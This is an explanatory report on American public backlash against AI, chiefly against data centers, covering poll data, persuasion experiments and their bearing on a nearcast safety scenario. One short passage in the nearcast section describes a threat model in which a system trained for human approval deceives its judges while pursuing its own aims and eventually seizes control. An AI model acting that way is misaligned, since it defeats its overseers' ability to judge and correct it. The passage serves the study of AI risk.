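# Public backlash against AI and its possible effects on frontier development

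## What a backlash against AI is, and why safety plans hold the public mood fixed

In a public backlash against artificial intelligence (AI), people turn against the technology and express this through organized action, votes or decisions as well as unfavorable opinions. In the United States, the most visible target has been data centers, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the side opposing development won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests related to data centers in the November 2026 midterm elections.

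The backlash also matters to people who worry about catastrophic accidents with AI. Many of them have published safety plans, which set out what developers or governments should do to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. These plans usually cover the period just before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, for example by automating most scientific research. Many are written as if political conditions will stay roughly the same.

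### What frontier development needs

Frontier development means building the most capable AI models, which requires computing power, money, staff and permissions. Computing power, or "compute", comes from specialized chips. Developers run thousands of these chips together for weeks or months to train a model, and need more of them afterwards to serve it to users.

Sites and electricity are the inputs most exposed to local anger. A data center needs land, a building permit and a grid connection, which county boards, utility regulators and state legislatures control. A company that one county refuses can apply in the next, so a refusal causes delay and expense before it reduces the company's compute. Voters have less direct influence over capital, but companies spend on data centers years before the revenue comes in, and investors who expect refusals or new taxes may demand higher returns.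 Staff can leave, and recruits can decline to join, if the people around them come to think badly of the work.

Governments can require companies to get permission before releasing a model. At a *Newsweek* webinar that Mills covered, Nick Penniman of the political reform group Issue One called for a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them. Governments can also help the industry. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) describes President Trump's order against state regulation of AI as a key priority of the industry. Trump issued the order although more than 70% of likely voters in a 2025 survey wanted state and federal regulators involved. Politicians will give this kind of support only as long as they think voters will tolerate it.

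### What counts as a backlash

Political scientists often define backlash more strictly. *Good to Know* (2024), an explainer for general readers from the political science site Good Authority, reserves the word for reactions that are intense, enduring and widespread, and that could damage the cause that set them off. Patterson (2023), in *Backlash to Climate Policy*, describes an abrupt and forceful reaction by many actors who want to reverse a policy, often by means that break with established procedures. Alter and Zürn (2020), in *Conceptualising backlash politics*, count a movement as backlash only if it seeks a return to an earlier social condition, has goals and tactics that are out of the ordinary, and has entered mainstream discourse.

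Much of what Americans did about data centers in 2026 would fail these tests. A ballot measure is an established procedure, and a resident who votes against a proposed data center may have no policy to reverse. The looser definition therefore suits AI better. It also leaves open whether the reaction harms or helps the cause at issue, which has to be settled with evidence. Researchers have argued over the term for longer in climate politics, yet *Climate policy backlash*, a systematic review of the literature, still found explanations ranging from reactionary behavior to ordinary politics, and potential for both positive and negative effects on policy.

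Under any definition, calling something a backlash means guessing what would have happened without the trigger. Good Authority makes this point and also cautions that people sometimes predict a backlash for their own ends. In the 1950s, for example, some opponents of school desegregation warned, often disingenuously, that fast integration would only increase white resentment.

### From opinion to binding decisions

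Discussions of "the backlash" often conflate unfavorable opinion, salience, organized action and binding decisions. Each can contribute to the next, but it may not.

Unfavorable opinion is what people express when a pollster asks, and it costs them nothing. Salience is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote, give money or act, as distinct from which side they take. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, makes the difference exact with a standard model of voting. Voter *i*'s satisfaction with a politician is

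U_i = a + B · Σ_j b_ij |S_ij − Q_j|^x + u_i

where S_ij is the position the voter wants on issue *j* and Q_j is the politician's position. B is negative, so a wider gap means less satisfaction. The exponent *x* lets large gaps count for more than their size, *a* is a constant, and u_i covers everything else. Opinion sits in S_ij. Salience is the weight b_ij, and each voter's weights add up to 1.

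Pollsters rarely observe those weights. They tend to ask for the "most important problem", and Wlezien shows that people name the issue for which the weight *multiplied by the gap* is largest. For example, an imaginary voter might have a weight of 0.4 and a gap of 5 on the cost of living, and a weight of 0.2 and a gap of 8 on AI (with *x* equal to 1). The products are 2.0 and 1.6, so the voter names the cost of living. If prices settle and the first gap shrinks to 3, its product falls to 1.2 and AI becomes the top problem, although neither AI nor the voter's view of it has changed. Wlezien found a similar pattern in real polls between 1973 and 2000, when more Americans named the economy as economic indicators worsened.

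This helps resolve an apparent contradiction in accounts of the 2026 elections. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credited opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races, and exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. Yet the pollster Brent Buchanan told the *Newsweek* webinar that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), registered voters named the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, and AI was not among the issues that at least 4% named. These results are compatible because an issue can be a major factor for many voters without being the deciding one for more than a few.

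Organized action takes more effort than voting. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, notes that even mass mobilization rarely involves more than a few percent of a population. In surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, about 6 to 7% of people had joined a lawful demonstration in the previous year, and about a quarter had signed a petition. Part of the reason is free riding, since neighbors who stay home benefit just as much if protesters stop a project. People who expect a low turnout also see little point in coming. In Klandermans's account, people overcome these obstacles through some mixture of hope that protest will work, identification with a group, a wish to express their views, and anger. The article gives the example of a waste incinerator planned next to a neighborhood, which can quickly make residents think of themselves as a group. A data center is similar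 in this respect, but a chatbot isn't because it has no neighbors.

A change in opinion also doesn't reliably produce a change in action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which AI systems tried to persuade people on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Persuasion raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but there was no evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on behavior went together. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while behavior changed mostly among people who already did. If AI politics works the same way, a campaign could bring many more people to town meetings without shifting the polls.

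The last link is a binding decision, such as a refused permit, a moratorium (a temporary legal halt to permits or construction) or a statute. Officials can ignore the public even when they have asked for its views. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three countries that sought public comment on AI risks and found that much of what citizens wrote did not make it into policy. Political scientists disagree about how often policy fails to reflect public opinion. Much of the literature finds that opinion has a substantial effect, especially on highly salient issues. *Democracy's Denominator* found little or no relationship across a broad range of issues. It started from hundreds of issues on the US national agenda between 1947 and 2000 rather than from the questions pollsters had asked.

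Ballot measures can let a small active group and a large, mildly hostile electorate make a binding decision about AI even when few voters consider it a priority. Someone has to organize to put a question on the ballot, or persuade a council to do so. After that, a voter who turned out because of grocery prices needs only an opinion about data centers to help block one. Low salience protects the industry much better where voters choose only between candidates.

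Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of this chain. Surveys measure opinion and, less well, salience, while experiments test what changes opinion. Protest records count organized action, and election returns and laws record decisions. Estimates of delay address whether those decisions slow frontier development. Older cases such as nuclear power show how the whole chain has played out for other technologies.

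### Nearcasting and the company called Magma

A nearcast is an analysis of how transformative AI could go if it arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, set out the method in 2022. The name comes from nowcasting, in which forecasters estimate who would win an election held today.

The scenario follows an imagined company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Karnofsky took the company and its training method from Ajeya Cotra's essay on the blog Cold Takes, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. Magma trains one system on many kinds of tasks by rewarding behavior that human judges approve of. This could teach the system to look good to its judges while pursuing its own aims, and it could eventually seize control.

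In Karnofsky (2022), *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, the fictional AI company Magma faces both "action risk", the chance that it deploys a dangerous system itself, and "inaction risk", the chance that it holds back and somebody less careful deploys one instead. Magma can delay deploying a system by 6 to 24 months for safety without much fear that a competitor will deploy one first, and can use that time to test its systems, improve its security and have weaker AI systems check stronger ones. The world has otherwise changed little. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial economic impact, but it has not yet automated science or made growth explosive.

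Karnofsky argues that many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another, so a planner needs a fixed picture to say anything definite. A world like today's is the easiest to picture in detail. It is also the most likely setting if transformative AI comes soon, which is when people will have the least time to work things out as they go. Analysts who repeat the exercise every few years also get a weak form of feedback from seeing how their advice changes.

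Karnofsky acknowledges that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that any nearcast will probably look silly in some respects afterwards. But Karnofsky argues that the evidence for the first point is not all that strong, and that past futurists rarely put probabilities on their predictions or used other practices that forecasters now recommend. Forecasters need to tell which features of a scenario are robust, just as one can predict a warmer climate over decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month. Karnofsky trusts predictions about what technology will be able to do more than predictions about how people will live or which products they will take up. On that view, public mood is one of the harder things to predict, which is a fair reason to hold it fixed in a first analysis. Karnofsky also presents the nearcast as a starting point. Analysts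 can later relax its assumptions by asking how the real world is likely to differ.

### Where the scenario depends on the public

The assumption that Magma has room to delay is the one most sensitive to public mood. Karnofsky suggests Magma might have this room because it has large advantages over its competitors in money, algorithms and talent, or because they are about as cautious as it is. An unpopular industry may find money and talent harder to get. Competitors' caution depends partly on how they expect courts, regulators and customers to react if something goes wrong, and public anger makes a harsh reaction more likely. But a rival in another country faces a different public, so anger at home could slow Magma without slowing the rival.

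Delaying transformative AI is also different from lengthening Magma's lead. The 6 to 24 months are the gap between Magma and the next developer, according to a footnote in Karnofsky's sequel, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*. If blocked data centers set every developer back by half a year, transformative AI would arrive later, but that gap would stay the same. A law that made every developer wait before releasing a model would help Magma more, because Magma could then wait without being overtaken.

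The sequel makes more assumptions of this sort. It introduces IAIA, an imagined international agency that tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. Its central tool is "informal legitimacy", meaning that governments commonly follow its advice by default. In an emergency, IAIA may urge governments to suppress dangerous AI by any means necessary, including the threat of military force.

| What the nearcast assumes | How public mood could change it |
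| --- | --- |
| Transformative AI is about a year away | Refused sites or dearer capital push the date back |
| Magma decides when to deploy its systems | New rules on testing or liability take part of that decision away |
| AI companies can make deals to ease the race between them | Voters who distrust the companies see collusion, or demand such deals |
| Governments follow IAIA's advice by default | Distrust of AI experts weakens the agency, or fear of AI strengthens it |
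| Governments will stop dangerous projects at high cost | Voters reward the cost, or punish it |

Karnofsky does consider politics. The caution of key actors is listed among the main uncertainties, and Magma is supposed to use any evidence that its systems are dangerous to argue for slowing AI development everywhere. But the scenario doesn't include a public that has made up its mind before the evidence arrives. This is somewhat at odds with the scenario's assumption that AI has already changed the economy substantially, which would have given many people reason to form a view. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) makes the general point that things might already be very different by the time the biggest challenges come. Some other safety plans do vary political will, meaning how much cost and delay governments and companies are ready to accept for safety.

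If the public turned sharply against AI before transformative AI was developed, people who want it developed safely could end up with more options or fewer. A government under pressure from voters might be able to impose a year of testing that no company would accept alone. It might equally respond by focusing on electricity prices and building permits, and leave careful developers with less money, less compute and a smaller lead.

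## What opinion surveys show about AI and data centers

Most of the rise in Americans' unfavorable opinion of AI came in 2023, while opposition to data centers grew quickly during 2026. The distinction matters for how governments will respond to pressure, because voters who fear AI want different things from voters who fear higher electricity bills.

### Opinion of AI in general

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has hardly moved since, with 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small differences since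 2023 could easily be due to chance.

Nearly all of the change therefore happened within about eight months, starting two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the same months, the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who were more excited fell from 15% to 10%. A change in wording probably doesn't explain the jump in concern. Pew's 2021 question began with a definition and included the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", but Pew had dropped that version by December 2022, when concern was only 1 point higher than in 2021.

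Concern about AI may have deepened since 2023 even though Pew's trend line has stayed flat, because someone who goes from mildly worried to very worried gives Pew the same answer both times. Other questions suggest that it has deepened, at least about jobs. In June 2026, 71% of Pew's respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) got almost the same result in March, when 70% expected fewer job opportunities. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worry technology could make their own job obsolete, 7 points more than a year earlier.

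Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults surveyed by Gallup and Bentley University in 2026 said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, after two years in which attitudes had improved.

Wording strongly affects all of these figures. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five surveys from 2026 by Pew, Gallup with Bentley, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, and Ipsos (for ABC News and *The Washington Post*).

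| Pollster and dates | Adults | What respondents chose between | Negative | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac, March 19–23 | 1,397 | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Gallup and Bentley, May 4–11 | 3,270 | More harm, more good, or a middle answer | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | Negative, positive or equal impact on the US over 10 years | 39% | 18% |
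| Pew, June 22–28 | 3,488 | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | 52% | 9% |
| Ipsos, October 9–13 | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% |

Negative views outnumber positive ones in every row, but the lead ranges from 15 points (Ipsos) to 43 (Pew). Much of that range comes from whether pollsters offer a middle answer, which more than a third of respondents chose in both the Pew and the Annenberg surveys. When they do, the positive share falls much further than the negative share. People who call AI good when they have to choose seem less sure than people who call it bad. The Ipsos poll supports this directly, since 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

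Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random from addresses or telephone numbers. Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

### Speed, safety rules and extinction

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked 2,140 adults in late September 2026 how fast AI is developing. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast, a quarter said about the right pace and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Pew Research Center had found a similar majority in February, when it surveyed 5,119 adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). *Roughly two-thirds of Americans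 say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% of them chose "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly".

More people want AI companies to slow down than to stop. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from September, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same preference that month. Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were against this.

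Quinnipiac's most widely quoted result is that 73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is a poor measure of how many people think a catastrophe is likely, because someone can be somewhat concerned about a remote possibility. Ipsos instead asked how large the risk was, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% for many jobs disappearing.

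The danger that most concerns the public also differs somewhat from the one in many safety plans. Karnofsky's nearcast is mostly about an AI system that pursues its own aims. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Rules against misuse would address the more common worry but might do little about the risk in Karnofsky's nearcast.

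### The rise in opposition to data centers

The best evidence on data centers comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed mostly the same people twice in 2026 and asked about both AI and data centers both times. The share of adults who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%.

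To tell whether such changes are more than chance, one needs the margin of error on the difference between two surveys, which is larger than the margin on either. For a share near 50%, the margin on a single survey is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n) × √d

where *n* is the number of respondents and *d* is the design effect, a correction for the precision lost when pollsters weight their sample to match the population. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives *n* = 1,320 and *d* = 1.67 for the summer survey, so the margin is 3.5 points. The spring survey had 1,330 respondents. If its design effect was about the same, its margin was also 3.5 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and √(3.5² + 3.5²) is about 4.9.

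The 12-point rise in opposition is more than twice that, while the 2-point fall in negative views of AI is only half of it. Annenberg's own 95% confidence intervals are consistent with this, running from 6.9 to 16.6 points for the rise in opposition and from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4 for negative views of AI.

In these ranges, the largest plausible rise in negative views of AI is well below the smallest plausible rise in opposition to data centers. That is stronger evidence of a difference than one change being statistically significant and the other not. Looking only at the 1,241 people who answered both surveys rules out any effect from differences between the two samples. Among them, opposition to data centers rose by 12.5 points, with a range of 9.0 to 16.1, and negative views of AI fell by 1.4 points, with a range that includes zero.

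Reported opposition also became more intense. The share of people strongly opposed rose from 31% to 44%, while the share somewhat opposed fell from 18% to 16%. Support fell from 21% to 14%.

Individual answers were less settled than these totals suggest. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers about data centers was 0.55, compared with 0.64 for their answers about AI's impact on the country. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found in June that few Americans claimed to know a lot about data centers, so opinion could probably move again in either direction.

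Another series shows a larger rise over a longer period. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reports that the share of Americans opposed to a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. With 1,000 people in each survey, the margin of error on the difference would be around 5 points, far smaller than the 22-point rise. McKenzie Wilson of the progressive polling firm Blue Rose Research told POLITICO that voters very rarely turn so negative so quickly.

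Polls generally find more opposition than support for data centers, but they differ on how much. In March, Annenberg found 49% opposed, while Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that Quinnipiac found 65% opposed to an AI data center in their community. But Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and 30% did. Of those who took a side, 70% were opposed. Most later polls found similar levels of opposition. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes October figures from CNBC showing 63% against a nearby AI data center and 13% for one. After the midterms, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* showed a majority still opposed.

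### Why people who use AI oppose the buildings too

Heavy AI users are more hopeful about what AI will do for the country, but they are about as hostile to a local data center as people who never use AI. Annenberg grouped its summer survey respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month, and defined "heavy" users as those who had used it many times or almost every day.

| Summer 2026 | Never used AI | Light users | Heavy users |
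| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI to be bad for the US overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect it to be bad for education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Expect it to be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Expect it to be bad for privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the gap in the first row holds after accounting for party, age, education, income and several other traits. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, says heavy users' optimism disappears when they are asked about concrete matters such as privacy, jobs or a data center nearby.

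This might be so for data centers because a chatbot works just as well when its computers are three states away, so a heavy user gains almost nothing from hosting them and faces the same local problems as everyone else. In Quinnipiac's poll, opponents of data centers most often cited electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). In Pennsylvania, almost half of voters had an unfavorable opinion of AI itself. The Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people there were troubled by noise, water, taxes and not understanding what the industry is.

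The difference between 64% and 60% is much smaller than the 25-point gap in views of AI overall. How much people used AI in spring also didn't predict whether they opposed data centers in summer. Use may still have some effect, since only 253 respondents had never used AI and a gap of several points in either direction could go unnoticed.

Not wanting a data center nearby can't be the whole explanation either. In the Ipsos poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centers anywhere in the United States, and only somewhat more opposed them in their own communities. People who just wanted the data centers built elsewhere would have no reason to oppose them nationally. Worries about the power grid, dislike of the companies or dislike of AI may all play a part.

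Still, general hostility to AI cannot explain the rise in opposition to data centers, because hostility to AI did not change over the same period. A company that paid for its own electricity and used less water might calm much of the local opposition without changing anyone's view of AI, and a campaign that persuaded people AI is safe might not reduce opposition to data centers. Demand for AI regulation also did not measurably rise with opposition to data centers. In both of Annenberg's surveys, about two-thirds of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and the change between the surveys was within the margin of error.

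### Young people and the parties

Young adults use AI more than older adults do, yet they have become more negative about it. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who said AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Gallup (2026) reports that the increase from 2025 to 2026 was the largest of any age group. It adds that other research with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures also found Gen Z adults becoming more negative about AI while adopting it.

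Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of under-30s were more concerned than excited about AI in June, the first majority in that group. This brings them about level with people in their 30s and 40s and with those over 65. In the Ipsos poll, under-30s were more negative than older people, with 65% calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and older.

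Young Americans seem to dislike AI partly for reasons related to data centers, as well as because of jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of people under 30 expected AI to be bad for employment, compared with 50% of people 65 and older. The age gap was wider on the environment, where 67% of the youngest group and 35% of the oldest expected harm. In the spring survey, 53% of the youngest group and 25% of the oldest expected AI to be bad for household utility costs. Opposition to local data centers was also highest among under-30s, at 70%. Each age group contains only a few hundred people, so the figures are rough.

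Democrats are more worried than Republicans on nearly every question. The gap was fairly small in Pew's June survey, where 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. AP-NORC found a wider gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI is developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll, run with *The Economist* on an opt-in panel, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

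Survey results differ on whether data centers are becoming a partisan issue. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported in July that attitudes had become more polarized over six months. In Annenberg's surveys, though, opposition rose by similar amounts in both parties, from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. In CNBC's October poll, 80% of Democrats opposed a nearby data center. The questions differ in wording and in how close the data center would be. The midterm campaign also came after Annenberg's last interviews, so polarization may have come later.

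President Trump's MAGA supporters come closer than any other group to wanting AI developed but its data centers built somewhere else. In a CNBC report excerpted by Political Wire, nearly 55% of them favored companies continuing to develop advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% favored a pause. But when asked about a data center less than 10 miles away, 40% were opposed and 29% were in favor.

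Neither party had won the public's trust on AI by the autumn. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. But POLITICO found that nearly half of voters saw Republicans as the party most eager to build data centers, up from 38% in January. If this trend continues, Republican officials may find it easier to ignore opponents who wouldn't have voted for them anyway, and Democratic officials may find it harder to compromise.

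### More use without more approval

AI use has grown quickly while public opinion of AI has been poor. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 49% of US adults said they used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). Only 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive impact on society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative one. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November.

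Annenberg's panel is an exception. The share of its respondents who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between spring and summer 2026, and from 25% to 34% among those 65 and older. It is unclear whether this is the start of a trend or a quirk of one panel.

People can find AI useful and still expect it to harm society. In the Ipsos poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, while 42% said it was good for society. For example, a student may like having AI's help with an essay but worry about the effects of everyone using it.

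Wider use of AI would improve public opinion only slightly, even if using AI makes people more positive about it. Comparing users with non-users can't establish whether it does, because people who already like AI are also more likely to use it. In Annenberg's summer survey, negative views were about 19 points more common among non-users than among all users. If another 16% of the population took up AI and came to think like current users, negative opinion would fall by about 3 points. A modest amount of bad news would cancel that out, so the industry can't count on wider use to make AI popular.

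### How much the issue weighs with voters

Few Americans put AI near the top of their concerns in 2026. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that respondents to an AP-NORC poll also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, although 72% of respondents to a separate poll opposed an AI data center in their community.

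Asking people to name their top issue is a poor way to track concern about a low-ranked issue like AI, which can become much more important to people before many of them name it first. Blue Rose Research used a finer method called maxdiff, which scores every issue by having respondents repeatedly pick the most and least important from short lists. In March 2026, AI ranked 30th out of 40 issues. But *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which the firm prepared for the climate coalition America Is All In, reports that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue the firm tracked.

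Some survey questions make data centers look more important to voters than they are. When POLITICO asked how a candidate's position on a local data center would affect people's support, 41% said they would be less likely to support a Republican who favored one, and 39% said the same of a Democrat. Such a question draws attention to the data center and leaves out everything else people know about the candidate. In the same poll, 46% didn't know where their own House candidate stood on the issue, which suggests it didn't matter much to them.

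Data centers can affect how people vote through electricity prices, even if few voters consider AI itself a priority. A voter who names the cost of living as the top issue and blames data centers for the power bill will appear in most polls as concerned about the economy. Polls on "AI" as an issue would miss such people.

### Opinion in other countries

American opinion of AI is unusual. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Ipsos found a similar divide in a 32-country survey published in 2026, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, Americans tended to call AI's present impact on society mixed, but those who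 took a side were negative by 35% to 10%.

Lack of familiarity doesn't explain the gap. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes what Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West," in which wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. People in richer countries may have more to lose from a change in how work is organized. Comparisons between countries need some caution because translated questions don't always mean the same thing and people in some countries are more reluctant to give a negative answer.

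The most important comparison for frontier development is between countries that could build the most capable models. Public anger in the United States could slow American developers without slowing rivals in countries more enthusiastic about AI. But enthusiasm does not give a country chips or researchers, so polls comparing countries are weak evidence of how fast a rival could catch up.

### What people would accept in exchange

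Much of the opposition to data centers appears to depend on the terms under which they are built. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide moratoriums softened when companies committed to paying related electricity costs and reducing local environmental harm. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the argument that more data centers would bring jobs and keep the country competitive with China. A reply that accepted construction but called for consumer and environmental protections, with tech companies paying their fair share, had a net score of +44, compared with +4 for a reply that called for slowing or stopping construction.

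The second reply also attacked "tech billionaires" and blamed data centers for harming people's health, so some respondents may have disliked its tone more than its policy. Even so, 40 points is a large difference between two messages that both criticize the industry. Many people who tell a pollster they oppose a data center would probably accept one on better terms.

People might not believe a company that offered to pay for the electricity. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Pollsters can ask people to assume that a developer will pay, but people at a county hearing have to decide whether it will keep its word.

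Polls are least informative about what people would give up. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but the question didn't say how long the delay would be or mention any personal sacrifice. A slower AI industry has no visible downside for most people. They might answer differently if it meant a later cancer drug, a smaller pension fund or a Chinese lead in military technology. Annenberg's spring survey suggests that medical delays could matter to people, since 57% expected AI to help medical research, the only one of 13 areas where hopes outweighed fears.

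The answer "strongly oppose" has a similar limit. It takes no more effort to give than "somewhat oppose", and it doesn't distinguish residents who will regularly attend planning board meetings from those who will soon forget the survey.

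## What experiments show about how opinion on AI moves

Polls can show that opinion has changed, but rarely why. To find out, researchers randomly assign people to see different messages, or none, and compare their answers afterwards. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck should come from the message. Such experiments can help answer whether public hostility to AI is firm, whether worry about jobs or bills turns into support for rules on dangerous models, and whether the industry could win people back.

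### How firmly people hold their views

*UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 UK adults, concluded that the British public has already made up its mind on AI. But people who have made up their minds can still change them if they sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

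Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, that is equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The measure is

effect = (average of treated group − average of control group) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation describes how widely opinions are spread. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 takes someone from the exact middle of the control group to a position ahead of 64% of it. An effect of 0.034 takes them ahead of only 51%.

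The policy had nothing to do with AI, so this is indirect evidence about opinion of AI, but it suggests that the main obstacle to persuasion is getting people to listen. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters over 18,978 conversations. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. But Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that nobody has found persuasion on this scale outside studies, although any political campaign could use the same technology.

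The effects of persuasion also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested AI conversations on British political issues. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% (2.94 points) more persuasive than reading a message it had written, which implies that conversations moved opinion by roughly 10 points and messages by roughly 7. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained, or about 4 points.

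Most experiments also leave out the rebuttals that opponents would normally make. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. Opponents would presumably give a similar warning about a chatbot that argued for the AI industry.

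Some messages about AI barely change opinion even in the short run. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Participants read forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. The dates had no meaningful effect on how soon people expected job losses or on their support for retraining or a universal basic income. AI has improved a great deal since the survey, and people might find the same forecasts more believable now.

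These results suggest that views on AI can probably be changed, but a single message seen in passing is unlikely to change them much or for long.

### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other worries

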